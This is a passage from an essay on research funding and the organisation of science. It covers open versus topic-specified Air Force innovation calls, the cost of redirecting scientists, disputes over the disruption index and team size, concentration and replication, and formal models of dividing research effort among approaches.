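Open calls also attracted different companies. Nearly 10 percent of their applicants already had venture capital, compared with about 2 percent in the specified calls, and more were in places like Silicon Valley. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers makes the two groups similar within a given call, but the open calls' applicants may still be the kind of company that benefits more from any award.

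Howell and colleagues tested whether open calls worked by attracting start-ups. Adjusting for each company's age, size and area of technology hardly changed the results. The effects on military contracts and original patents also came mainly from older companies, whereas they should have been largest among young ones if attracting start-ups were the explanation.

Second, they compared the specified calls with each other, judging a call's breadth by how much the proposals it received differed. Winning a broader call led to more and better patents than winning a narrow one, but they found no clear difference for venture capital. An earlier study by Howell found strong benefits from the Department of Energy's awards to small companies. That department's topics are much broader than the Air Force's, but it also gives more of its awards to newcomers, so breadth may not be the whole explanation.

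A third analysis covered 507 companies that had applied to a call with a topic set by the funder and later to an open one. Winning the open call raised these companies' chance of getting a military contract by about 15 percentage points and of getting a highly original patent by about 11. The effect on venture capital was no longer clear after the usual adjustments.

Differences between the applicants may explain much of the effect on investment, but they probably don't explain all of the effect on contracts and patents. Howell and colleagues calculated that, under very cautious assumptions, hidden differences could account for about half of the gap in contracts. The test with 507 companies is the most convincing, though even these companies may have applied to the open call because they had just come up with a good idea. That would still count in favour of open calls, since they couldn't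 have submitted the idea to a call that specified a different topic.

Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the same researchers, uses the weapons company Anduril as its success story. Anduril got its first government contract through an open call in 2019, and by 2024 it had won more than $750 million in defence contracts. But it already had venture capital when it applied and might have done just as well without the award. The summary also suggests that open calls work best for technologies that, unlike nuclear submarines, are modular, fairly cheap to start developing and useful to civilians.

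The study doesn't show that the Air Force should stop specifying topics. If it needs a replacement for silver paint, perhaps nobody will propose one unless asked. The Air Force has aimed to spend 80 percent of the programme's budget on open calls and 20 percent on specified ones, which seems a sensible hedge.

This programme also differs greatly from basic research. The Air Force was paying for applied work, and once a company had explained a product, someone at the Air Force could usually tell whether it would be useful. The Air Force and the companies each knew things the other didn't, whereas in a preparadigmatic field nobody may know what the question is, and the evaluators of an open call would have no agreed way to score the proposals. The study does show that a funder with a practical mission doesn't have to specify the problems.

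Researchers will be able to learn more from the programme as it gets older, including whether open calls eventually produce SBIR mills of their own. Nearly all the applicants to the 2020 open calls were new to the programme, so it was too early to tell. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2025. Clouse (2026) reports in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization* that the Air Force opened a new round of competitions in April 2026, after Congress extended the programme through fiscal year 2031.

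### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

A funder that sets a topic must also find people to work on it. The NIH does this by setting aside money for research on a particular disease, method or group of patients, then inviting scientists to apply. The scientists still choose how to study the topic. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) notes that funding agencies have long assumed scientists will adjust their research in response to such offers, without knowing whether scientists do or how much it costs.

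*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used scientists' decisions about whether to apply for NIH grants to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change topic. Scientists were more likely to apply when the NIH offered more money, but according to a summary by the American Economic Association, the topic's similarity to their earlier work mattered much more.

According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that a small change requires a substantial amount of funding.

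If an extra $1 million quadruples the total, the original amount was about $330,000. A funder with $20 million a year could then support 60 scientists who stay close to their existing work, or 15 who move by one standard deviation.

This makes a coordinated agenda look worse than it is, because the 15 scientists can spend the extra money on staff and equipment, and so get more done than 15 scientists with ordinary grants. Myers also found that the scientists who pursue targeted grants tend to be more productive, which may more than make up for the higher cost. In the earlier version, Myers judged that directed and undirected research had roughly similar costs and benefits at current levels of funding. The finding is that a funder can't set a new topic and expect good scientists to switch to it for an ordinary grant, not that targeted research is poor value.

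Scientists may be reluctant to switch topics because they would have to learn new techniques, buy new equipment and compete with people who have studied the new topic for years. They may also think it is a bad topic. In that case their reluctance comes from their research taste, and a funder who offers enough to overcome it is paying them to ignore their own judgement. But that judgement can be wrong, as it was when the computer scientists whom ARPA supported in the 1960s didn't want a network.

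Funders pay least for agendas that keep scientists close to their current work, but those agendas also change research the least. A funder who wants to start a new field might do better to train students, who have less expertise to abandon, than to draw established scientists away from their work. Myers's results are consistent with this idea, but the study did not test it.

The studies also don't show whether redirecting researchers is easier or harder in a field without a paradigm. It could be easier because they have fewer specialised methods and instruments to give up. It could be harder because taking up a rival school's question can mean doubting one's basic beliefs about the subject. An early electrical researcher who thought attraction was fundamental would have had to learn a new technique and also accept that he might have misunderstood what electricity was.

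## What publication records show about team size and concentration

Publication databases cover tens of millions of papers, far more than any comparison of grants, but they don't record who chose each question. Researchers who use them have to rely on what they can count, such as how many authors a paper has or how often the same people write about a topic. These are imperfect substitutes, because a funder may have assigned a problem to a team of two, and a team of thirty may have formed because all its members liked the same idea.

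### How the disruption index works

A citation count shows how much attention a paper got, but not whether it started something new or improved something old. In 2017 Funk and Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index, which tries to tell these apart by looking at what else later papers cite. If they cite a paper and ignore the work it drew on, it has apparently replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably extended it. The formula is

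D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

- n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it together with its references, and twelve cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12) = 0.2. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a paper scores 1 when later papers cite it but none of its references.

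Good work can get a low score. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Bak and colleagues proposed a model of "self-organized criticality", and most papers that cite it don't cite its predecessors. Davis and colleagues turned a gas of sodium atoms into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had long predicted. Later papers almost always cite that work together with its predecessors, so it gets a low score, even though it won Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize.

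### Small teams and large teams

Wu and his colleagues calculated the index for patents, software projects and papers published between 1954 and 2014, drawing the papers from a database of about 42 million. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2019. Measured by rank against other works, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software as teams grew from one person to fifty. Single authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent for disruption. Teams of ten were more likely to write highly cited papers, but these mostly developed ideas that were already prominent.

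Large and small teams often do different kinds of research, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes. After they adjusted for subject, using about a hundred variables based on titles and abstracts, nearly two-thirds of the difference between large and small teams remained. This rules out the simplest explanation, that original people prefer small teams, but a scientist may still choose large teams for some kinds of projects and small teams for others.

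Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other scientists took longer to notice their results. This suggests that leaving some people out of a popular programme can be useful, since they may revive ideas that others have dropped.

But small teams that acknowledged funding from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers might be cautious, that applicants might expect them to be, or that a funded team might feel bound by its proposal. If the last explanation is right, being bound by a plan matters more than team size, which would fit the comparison between Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grant holders.

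### The quarrel over reference lists

Larger teams usually cite more papers, and a longer reference list can lower a paper's score even when nothing else about the paper changes. The table shows the earlier example as it would look if the paper had listed ten references instead of three. The same eight papers would cite it, but two of them would now also cite one of the added references, and many more papers would cite only the references.

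| Later papers | Three references | Ten references |
|---|---|---|
| Cite only the new paper | 6 | 4 |
| Cite the paper and a reference | 2 | 4 |
| Cite only the references | 12 | 32 |
| **Disruption index** | **0.2** | **0** |

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found that the average disruption score across 47 million papers fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 references, becoming negative at about 11, and then levelled off near zero. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. When they recalculated the scores, larger teams' papers were rated as more disruptive.

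They also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure is also much better at distinguishing famous work. It ranks a randomly chosen Nobel-winning paper above a randomly chosen ordinary one 98 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the standard index. For papers behind *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, the standard index's figure is only 26 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

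Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), pointing out that the new measure gives the sodium paper a score of +0.61, while the standard index gives it −0.55. The sodium paper closely followed an experiment with rubidium, its most cited reference, and scores −0.59 against that reference alone. But the new measure counts every reference equally, including two much less cited papers about traps for atoms, against which the sodium paper scores +0.89 and +0.96.

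This is a serious problem for the new measure. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper, and 80 of them also cite the famous result it built on. Another 220 papers cite the famous result but not the new paper. Against that reference, the new paper scores (20 − 80)/(20 + 80 + 220), or about −0.19. Now suppose it also has four obscure references, each cited by only 20 later papers, all of which also cite the new paper. Against each of these it scores (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, because the obscure references have too few citations to produce a negative score. The average over all five references is 0.44, so the paper appears quite disruptive even though four-fifths of the papers that cite it treat it as an addition to someone else's discovery.

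A paper cited much more often than its references will therefore nearly always get a high score. Lin and colleagues found that 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers had negative scores on the standard index, and that 106 of those had positive scores on the new measure. This may be largely because prize-winning papers usually have a great many citations. Papers by larger teams also get somewhat more citations.

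Huang and Xie's deletion test has a related weakness. They had to remove more references from larger teams' papers, so they were more likely to remove the one famous result a paper built on. They acknowledged that deletion changes which predecessors a paper appears to have, and didn't claim that adding authors causes disruption.

Lin and colleagues made a simpler comparison, among papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. Teams, especially those of ten or more, were more likely than single authors to write papers in the lowest 5 percent of disruption scores. This supports the original finding that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, at least for the most strongly developmental papers. The original claim that small teams are better at disrupting is more doubtful, because this comparison covers only the bottom of the scale. The size of any difference is also in doubt. Huang and Xie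 cite a 2025 analysis by Petersen and colleagues in which the link between team size and disruption largely disappeared after adjusting for the numbers of references and citations. The finding that small teams use older and less popular sources doesn't depend on disruption scores.

The argument would be easier to settle if people agreed on which papers were disruptive. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) calls a better set of test papers the most urgent need. It also warns against judging an index by how well it finds Nobel winners, comparing this to expecting a general fitness test for schoolchildren to identify future world champions. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, showed that a great many papers have nearly identical disruption scores close to zero, so a large difference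 in rank may reflect a tiny difference in the index.

### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023 Park and colleagues used the index to report that science and technology had become less disruptive over time. Critics soon asked whether missing data had caused the measured decline. A paper with no recorded references gets the highest possible score, because no later paper can be counted as also citing its references. According to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), a substantial number of papers may appear to have few or no references only because their records are faulty.

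Suppose 10 percent of papers from 1950 and 2 percent of papers from 2000 have no references in their records. If those papers score one and all others score zero, the average score falls from 0.10 to 0.02 because the records became more complete.

Park and colleagues answered in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains after they exclude papers without references, so missing reference lists can't explain all of it. The decline also appears in two datasets and on four alternative measures.

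Longer reference lists might still explain much of the decline. Authors now cite more papers than they used to, and excluding papers without references doesn't change that. One of the four alternative measures records only whether a paper's score is above zero, but Huang and Xie found that the average score drops below zero as lists lengthen, so this measure could fall for the same reason. Another, based on the ages of the references that later papers cite, seems less vulnerable. There may well have been a real decline, but nobody should rely much on estimates of its size, or attribute it to planning or any other single change in how people organise science.

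### Flat teams and tall teams

In a team of ten, a professor might design the study and the other nine carry it out, or most of the ten might help decide what to do. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) measures this difference using 89,575 statements in which authors report who did what, collected from four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. It counts authors as leaders if they did things like conceiving the study, supervising it or writing the paper. A team's "L-ratio" is the share of its members who are leaders, so it would be 0.1 for the professor's team and 0.8 for a team in which eight of the ten led.

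Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict the L-ratio of another 16.4 million papers from information such as the authors' careers and earlier topics. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the true ratios, so they accounted for a little under half of the variation.

Flat teams, those with high L-ratios, were more likely to combine topics in unusual ways and less likely to develop existing ideas. Their papers got fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. In tall teams, leaders published more and supporting members published less. The pattern remained when the same person moved between teams, after adjusting for team size and the members' career ages.

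Some of the evidence on flat teams uses the disruption index, so it has the same problems as the research on team size, but the results on unusual combinations and later citations don't depend on that index. Xu and colleagues left open whether flatness causes any of these results. The type of project may instead affect how the team is organized, since a professor with a routine project may have no reason to involve the rest of the team in deciding what to study.

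*Not Just Large* (2026), a study of teams in different countries, notes that earlier research reached opposite conclusions about hierarchy and innovation depending on how it defined leadership. Flat teams appear more disruptive when studies count supervision and coordination as leading, as Xu and colleagues did. Studies also disagree about whether teams are becoming flatter. Xu and colleagues estimated that the share of teams in which under half the members lead rose from 50 percent in 1950 to 70 percent in 2015, whereas *Not Just Large* found teams becoming flatter in every country it examined. It is probably too early to tell a laboratory director to reorganise on this evidence, though letting more people help choose the question is easy to try.

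### Large fields and dead stars

Attention can become concentrated without anybody planning it. In 2021, Chu and Evans studied 90 million papers to see what happens as a field grows. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, summarises their finding that as more research goes into a field, a new paper tends to get a smaller share of its attention, the established canon gets harder to challenge, and progress doesn't keep pace with the number of papers.

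A reader who faces thousands of new papers a year may well fall back on the ones everybody knows. But large fields are often old, and some may have a stable canon because the canon is right, so citations alone can't show which explanation applies to a given field.

The deaths of leading scientists provide a better test, because they remove one source of concentration from a field at a time that usually has little to do with the state of the research. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. For each paper that a scientist had recently published as head of a laboratory, they used a program to group the papers most similar in content into a small subfield. One such subfield centered on a 1998 paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died of cancer in 2003.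 The team compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

After a star's death, the star's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while other researchers published about 9 percent more. The other researchers' increase was largest among highly cited papers, with about 38 percent more in the top 1 percent by citations and no increase in the bottom half.

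Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before, and they were not the star's old rivals. They worked on its mainstream topics but brought in ideas from elsewhere and mostly didn't build on the star's work. They didn't overturn it either, since their papers weren't radically disruptive by the disruption index. Azoulay and colleagues described many small revolutions rather than one big one.

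Few of the stars had formal control over grants or journals in the five years before they died. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel, and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to compete with someone so eminent, and the increase in their publications was larger after the deaths of the most cited stars. Collaborators' positions may have mattered more than the stars' own, because where a star's collaborators had served on review panels, outsiders did not clearly publish more after the death.

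So a field can have something like a coordinated agenda with no one in charge, because able people avoid certain questions out of deference. This is a drawback of relying on the research taste of a few admired individuals, and it doesn't show up in a list of their achievements. There was also a loss on the other side, since the collaborators' work shrank and the rise in the total number of papers was small enough to be chance.

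Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying the result to fields that work very differently from biomedicine, which has had a widely shared framework for decades. They found that outsiders increased their output by about 22 percent in subfields whose papers were less alike, but by only 7 percent where the papers were more alike. The difference could be chance. If it is real, outsiders may find it easier to enter a field that hasn't settled on its questions, so one star's influence there might do less damage.

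### Independent confirmation

Concentration may also affect whether published results are true. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a human gene with results from a large set of automated experiments. They counted a claim as replicated if the automated result went in the same direction. By this easy standard, 56 percent of claims replicated, while about 50 percent would by chance alone.

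They then looked at 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that showed a consistent effect in the automated experiments. They called a community centralised if a few people had written most of the papers about a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralised community were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. A claim with a 67 percent chance of replicating in the least centralised community would therefore have about a 42 percent chance in the most centralised.

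Claims with a lot of published support were about 45 percent more likely to replicate if decentralised communities had studied them. If all the support came from a centralised community, such a claim was about as reliable as one from a single paper. Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed 99 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for pairs that didn't. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from researchers confirming their own mistakes.

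Causation could also run the other way. Independent laboratories may prefer to work on effects that are strong and easy to reproduce, leaving the fragile ones to the people who first reported them. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, which helps, but they couldn't observe why a laboratory had taken up a claim.

A centralised community does not necessarily have a manager, since its members may just keep working with their friends. A funder could also coordinate independent work by paying three unconnected laboratories to check an important claim by different methods. This would be valuable in a field without a paradigm, where repeated agreement among members of one school can easily look like progress, but the schools would first have to agree on what counts as a check.

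### Cautious choices in biomedicine

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* that biomedical researchers, left to themselves, don't spread out sensibly over the available problems. They treated biomedical knowledge as a network that scientists uncover one experiment at a time, and inferred researchers' strategies from millions of articles published over 30 years. Most researchers stayed close to molecules already known to be important, which is probably good for their careers but slows discovery. In their model, the field would learn faster if scientists took more risks and repeated each other less, especially once the field was mature.

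Later work on drugs suggests the same thing. *The clinical trials puzzle* found that developers keep returning to proteins that others have already tested. They try an average of only about 21 new targets a year, and 17 percent of all the drugs in the study targeted the same protein. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists combine only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and combine them faster when they come from papers close together in the citation network. Scientists may have tried some of the neglected combinations without success, since negative results often go unpublished.

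Laboratories that choose experiments independently can duplicate much of each other's work. Suppose 100 laboratories each pick one of 100 equally promising experiments without knowing what the others have picked. On average, they will carry out only about 63 different experiments. If half of their choices fall on the ten most fashionable, the number drops to about 48. A coordinator who only kept a list of who was doing what could get all 100 done.

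Some repetition is useful, however. Of the claims that Danchev and colleagues studied, 89 percent had support from only one paper. Biomedicine may therefore have too many people working around the same famous molecules and too few checking any particular result. A coordinator would need to discourage crowding around those molecules, fund replication, collect failed experiments, and protect the careers of people who took risks, which is nearly the opposite of asking everyone to work on one agreed priority.

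Coordination also requires a shared list of possible experiments. Rzhetsky and colleagues could recognise a neglected experiment because biologists agree on what a molecule is and what counts as an interaction between two of them. Electricians before Franklin had no such list to divide up. Caution may have hindered them less than it hinders a mature field, as the model suggests, but they also couldn't agree on which phenomena were central enough to stay close to.

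## Models and experiments on dividing effort among approaches

Biomedical researchers who concentrate on the same few molecules may each be making a sensible choice. If everyone agrees that one approach is the most promising, each person has a good reason to take it, and nobody tries the others. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a community should deal with this. The title refers to how a research community's members are spread across competing approaches.

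Kitcher, a philosopher, imagined chemists choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49. Lavoisier then does an experiment, after which the evidence favours his theory by 51 to 49. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all switch theories that afternoon, which is a poor use of their effort when the two theories are so close.

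Kitcher's real-world example was continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thought geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit was unreasonable.

### A hundred researchers and two approaches

Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches to a problem. If *n* people work on the first and *m* on the second, their chances of success are

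0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20)) and 0.3 × (1 − e^(−m/20)).

The first approach is twice as promising as the second, but each extra person adds less than the one before. With all 100 people on the first approach, its chance of success is about 60 percent. Moving 40 of them to the second approach lowers that to 57 percent and gives the second a 26 percent chance. If the approaches are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.43 × 0.74, or about 32 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 68 percent.

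| On the first approach | On the second | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 80 | 20 | 66.7% |
| 63 | 37 | 68.2% |
| 60 | 40 | 68.2% |
| 50 | 50 | 67.4% |
| 0 | 100 | 29.8% |

The best split is about 63 to 37, but anything between 50 to 50 and 75 to 25 is nearly as good. A planner would need to give the second approach a reasonable number of people, but wouldn't need to calculate the exact split. As with the Manhattan Project's parallel approaches, the gain from splitting effort would be smaller if both could fail for the same reason.

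On these figures, if a field has fewer than about 25 researchers, all of them should work on the first approach, because it isn't crowded yet. So it isn't necessarily a mistake for everyone in a small field to work on one idea.

### Prizes for being first

Kitcher also argued that selfish scientists may divide their work better than high-minded ones. Suppose only the first person to solve the problem gets any credit, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be that person. (If both approaches work, a coin toss decides which was first.) With all 100 researchers on the first approach, each has a 0.6 percent chance of getting the credit. Someone who moves alone to the second approach has about a 1 percent chance, so moving improves that person's odds. People keep moving until about 20 have done so. Without any planning, the community then has a 66.7 percent chance of success,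 almost as good as under the best plan.

The philosopher Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this custom, which can seem unfair to the runner-up, helps spread scientists efficiently across approaches, because society gains little from discovering the same thing twice.

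The argument is weaker if an approach needs a critical mass of people. Suppose an approach needs 40 people to reach its full chance of success, and a fraction *x* of them gives it 3*x*² − 2*x*³ of that chance. Suppose too, as Kitcher did to keep the algebra simple, that at most one approach can work. A researcher who leaves the crowded first approach now has only about a 0.06 percent chance of winning, a tenth of what they had before, so nobody leaves. But a laboratory director who moves 20 people to the second approach gives it a 15 percent chance, or 0.75 percent for each of them, which is more than they had before. In this example, researchers divide their work well only because somebody can tell 20 people what to work on. Kitcher concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

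The models also assume that researchers know the odds and how many people are working on each approach. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, who criticised both Kitcher and Strevens, found that slightly weakening these assumptions undermines the claim that the priority rule produces the best split. Weisberg's project summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains this finding.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objected that Strevens had assumed published findings would hold up. If many don't, discovering the same thing a second time is valuable, but the priority rule discourages people from trying. This objection is serious in biomedicine, where only one paper supported most of the claims about drugs and genes that Danchev and colleagues studied.

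### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) presents a model in which researchers have to discover how good an approach is by trying it. Each square on a 101 by 101 grid represents an approach, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Neighbouring squares represent similar approaches. The height of a square represents the importance of what a researcher would learn there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills.

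Simulated scientists start at random places on the flat ground and move one square at a time. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, if those look good, while "mavericks" prefer unvisited squares.

After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had explored only 17 percent of the squares on the hills, while 400 mavericks explored 90 percent in 200 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks had helped followers who were stuck. Since original work is probably more expensive, they recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

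Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the code and found that much of this result came from programming errors. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but the code also let them move to one that was equally good. On flat ground, a follower would take a step, detect its own earlier visit to the square it had just left, and go back. It could spend the rest of the simulation moving between the same two squares. A different problem made the controls stand still 98 percent of the time on flat ground.

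The table shows how much of the hills groups of 100 explored once Alexander and colleagues had corrected the errors.

| Type of scientist | After 200 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 23% | 23% |
| Mavericks | 37% | 37% |
| Controls | 67% | 74% |
| "Swarm" that keeps its distance | 86% | 99% |

Controls, who pay no attention to anyone, now did much better than mavericks. The mavericks also no longer helped the followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23 percent of the hills on their own and 21 percent when they shared the grid with 50 mavericks.

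The swarm was a new type based on models of flocking animals. Its members steer away from anyone who gets too close, and occasionally realize which way the nearest peak lies. Alexander and colleagues warned against giving much weight to its high score, because the other types stop when they reach a peak and the swarm doesn't. But they showed that a community in which everyone behaves the same way can search very well.

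Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, tried to defend the idea that a mixture is best. She thought the original followers were unrealistic even without the errors, because they spent much of their time repeating other people's work. The economist John Hicks, by contrast, built on Keynes's *General Theory* without repeating it. Thoma replaced followers with "extractors", who do work similar but not identical to somebody's success, and mavericks with "explorers", who move as far as they can from what others have done.

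Thoma also let scientists see and move further than one square. When they could move only one, groups of only explorers did best early on. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15 percent of the available significance, compared with 8 percent for an even mixture of explorers and extractors. With a range of three squares or more, mixed groups did best, because extractors could learn of distant successes and follow them up. The mixed groups' advantage grew with the range, up to the ten squares that she tested.

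Mixed groups also had more consistent results. At a range of ten, the standard deviation after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for groups of only extractors and 3.1 points for groups with 40 percent explorers. But when everyone could see and reach the whole grid, overall progress slowed again because extractors rushed to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

At a range of ten, extractors each found more than four times as much as explorers. A scientist who wanted only to make important discoveries would therefore choose to be an extractor, even though the group needs explorers. Thoma suggested that fame and grants for novel work might make up the difference. Another option, based on Manso's theory of tolerating failure, could be to promise explorers that they won't lose their jobs because of a bad start.

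Choosing a ratio of explorers to extractors from these simulations would be unwise. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language, but found that small changes in the simulated scientists' rules changed the results considerably. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that diversity and learning from others help only when the problem is hard enough. Thoma's finding about range may be the most useful, because it gives a reason why original work needs an audience.

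### When less communication helps

Researchers who share all their results may also agree too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his models, scientists choose between two methods, try the one they currently think is better, and update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

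Suppose ten laboratories know that an old treatment works half the time. A new one works 60 percent of the time, but they don't know that. Each laboratory tries the new treatment on ten patients and drops it if it has worked in fewer than half of the cases the laboratory knows about.

If they share their results, they all see the same 100 cases. The new treatment has about a 1.7 percent chance of having worked in fewer than 50, in which case all ten laboratories drop it and nobody collects the data that would show they were wrong. If they don't share at first, each laboratory has a 17 percent chance of dropping the better treatment, but there is practically no chance that all ten will, so somebody keeps testing it and can persuade the others later. The drawback is that one or two laboratories will usually be wrong for a while.

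Zollman's simulations showed the same trade-off. Communities in which everyone heard from everyone learned faster but more often settled on the worse method. Stubborn scientists could also prevent that mistake, because they kept testing a method after a few bad results. But when stubborn scientists also communicated poorly, they took far too long to agree.

Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients reported no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria cause many ulcers. If fewer people had heard of the 1954 study, or believed it, someone might have discovered this much sooner.

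Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that limiting communication helps only when learning is difficult, which happens when the methods are nearly equal, there are few scientists or the studies are small. The treatment example is just as sensitive to such conditions. If each laboratory has 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that sharing will mislead everyone falls below one in a billion. If the new treatment works only 51 percent of the time and each laboratory has ten patients, the chance is about 38 percent, though the mistake would then matter much less.

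Experiments with people haven't clearly supported the case for less communication either. In Mason and Watts's *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), groups of 16 people searched a complicated hidden landscape online, and the better-connected groups did better.

Keeping scientists apart is also a clumsy solution. A funder could instead let everyone share results and pay one laboratory to keep testing the treatment the others had dropped. That requires only a little coordination, but the funder has to be willing to support work that nearly all experts consider finished.

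### Choosing a question

In the models so far, researchers choose among ways of working on a topic. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) examines how far from existing knowledge a researcher's next question should be.

They put all possible questions on a line, with similar questions close together. The answers change unpredictably along the line, but nearby questions tend to have similar answers, so answering one helps people guess the answers to those around it. The guesses become less reliable the further a question is from one that has been answered.

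Let one unit be the distance past the last known answer at which a guess becomes too uncertain to act on. If a researcher answers a question *d* units past that point, people can also make better guesses about everything in between. For distances up to four units, the discovery is worth

d × (1 − d/6).

This gives 0.83 for a question one unit away, 1.33 for two, 1.50 for three and 1.33 for four. A question that is too close teaches people little they couldn't have guessed, while one that is too far away leaves them with poor guesses about the questions in between.

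The most valuable next question is therefore three units away, but a researcher will choose a closer one because initial guesses are worse for distant questions, which makes finding an answer take more effort. For example, if the model's cost parameter is 0.6, the researcher does best by choosing a question about 2.2 units away, with a 50 percent chance of answering it. At three units, the most effort worth making would give only a 43 percent chance. Carnehl and Schneider concluded that researchers choose questions that are too narrow and still fail too often. The model's researchers care about how useful their discoveries are to society, so university rewards for safe publications aren't the only cause.

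Each researcher also ignores how their choice affects later researchers. In the model, researchers left to themselves advance in short steps and never go back to fill in a gap. A funder might instead pay someone to attempt a "moonshot", a question much further away than is best in the short run. The table compares a first discovery three units away with one six units away, each followed by the most valuable next discovery.

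| | First discovery three units away | First discovery six units away |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of the first discovery** | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| **Best next question** | Three units further on | Halfway back |
| **Value of the second discovery** | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| **Uncertainty about the second answer** | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| **Total value** | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The moonshot is worth less at first, but it makes the next question more valuable and easier to answer, because the researcher has a known answer on each side. With the same cost parameter of 0.6, a researcher who follows a successful moonshot has about a 68 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent for one who takes the next step on the ladder. The moonshot itself is much less likely to succeed, since the effort that gives a 50 percent chance at 2.2 units gives only about 32 percent at six. Carnehl and Schneider found that a moonshot is worthwhile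 if the funder is patient and the cost parameter is neither very low nor very high.

Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, stressed that the case for moonshots depends on research costs. When research is free, a planner with two periods never chooses a moonshot because, as the table shows, both routes end with a total value of 3.0 but the moonshot gives society less in the meantime. Gans also found that researchers spend too much time filling in gaps if several related papers share the credit for being useful, whereas rewarding unique contributions encourages them to move outwards.

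A funder who wants a moonshot has to choose a distant question or pay people to look for one, which is a reason for funders to give some direction. But this justifies only an occasional distant project rather than keeping everyone on the funder's question. After each such project, researchers can choose their own questions in the gap between it and earlier work.

### How good data can hide the best option

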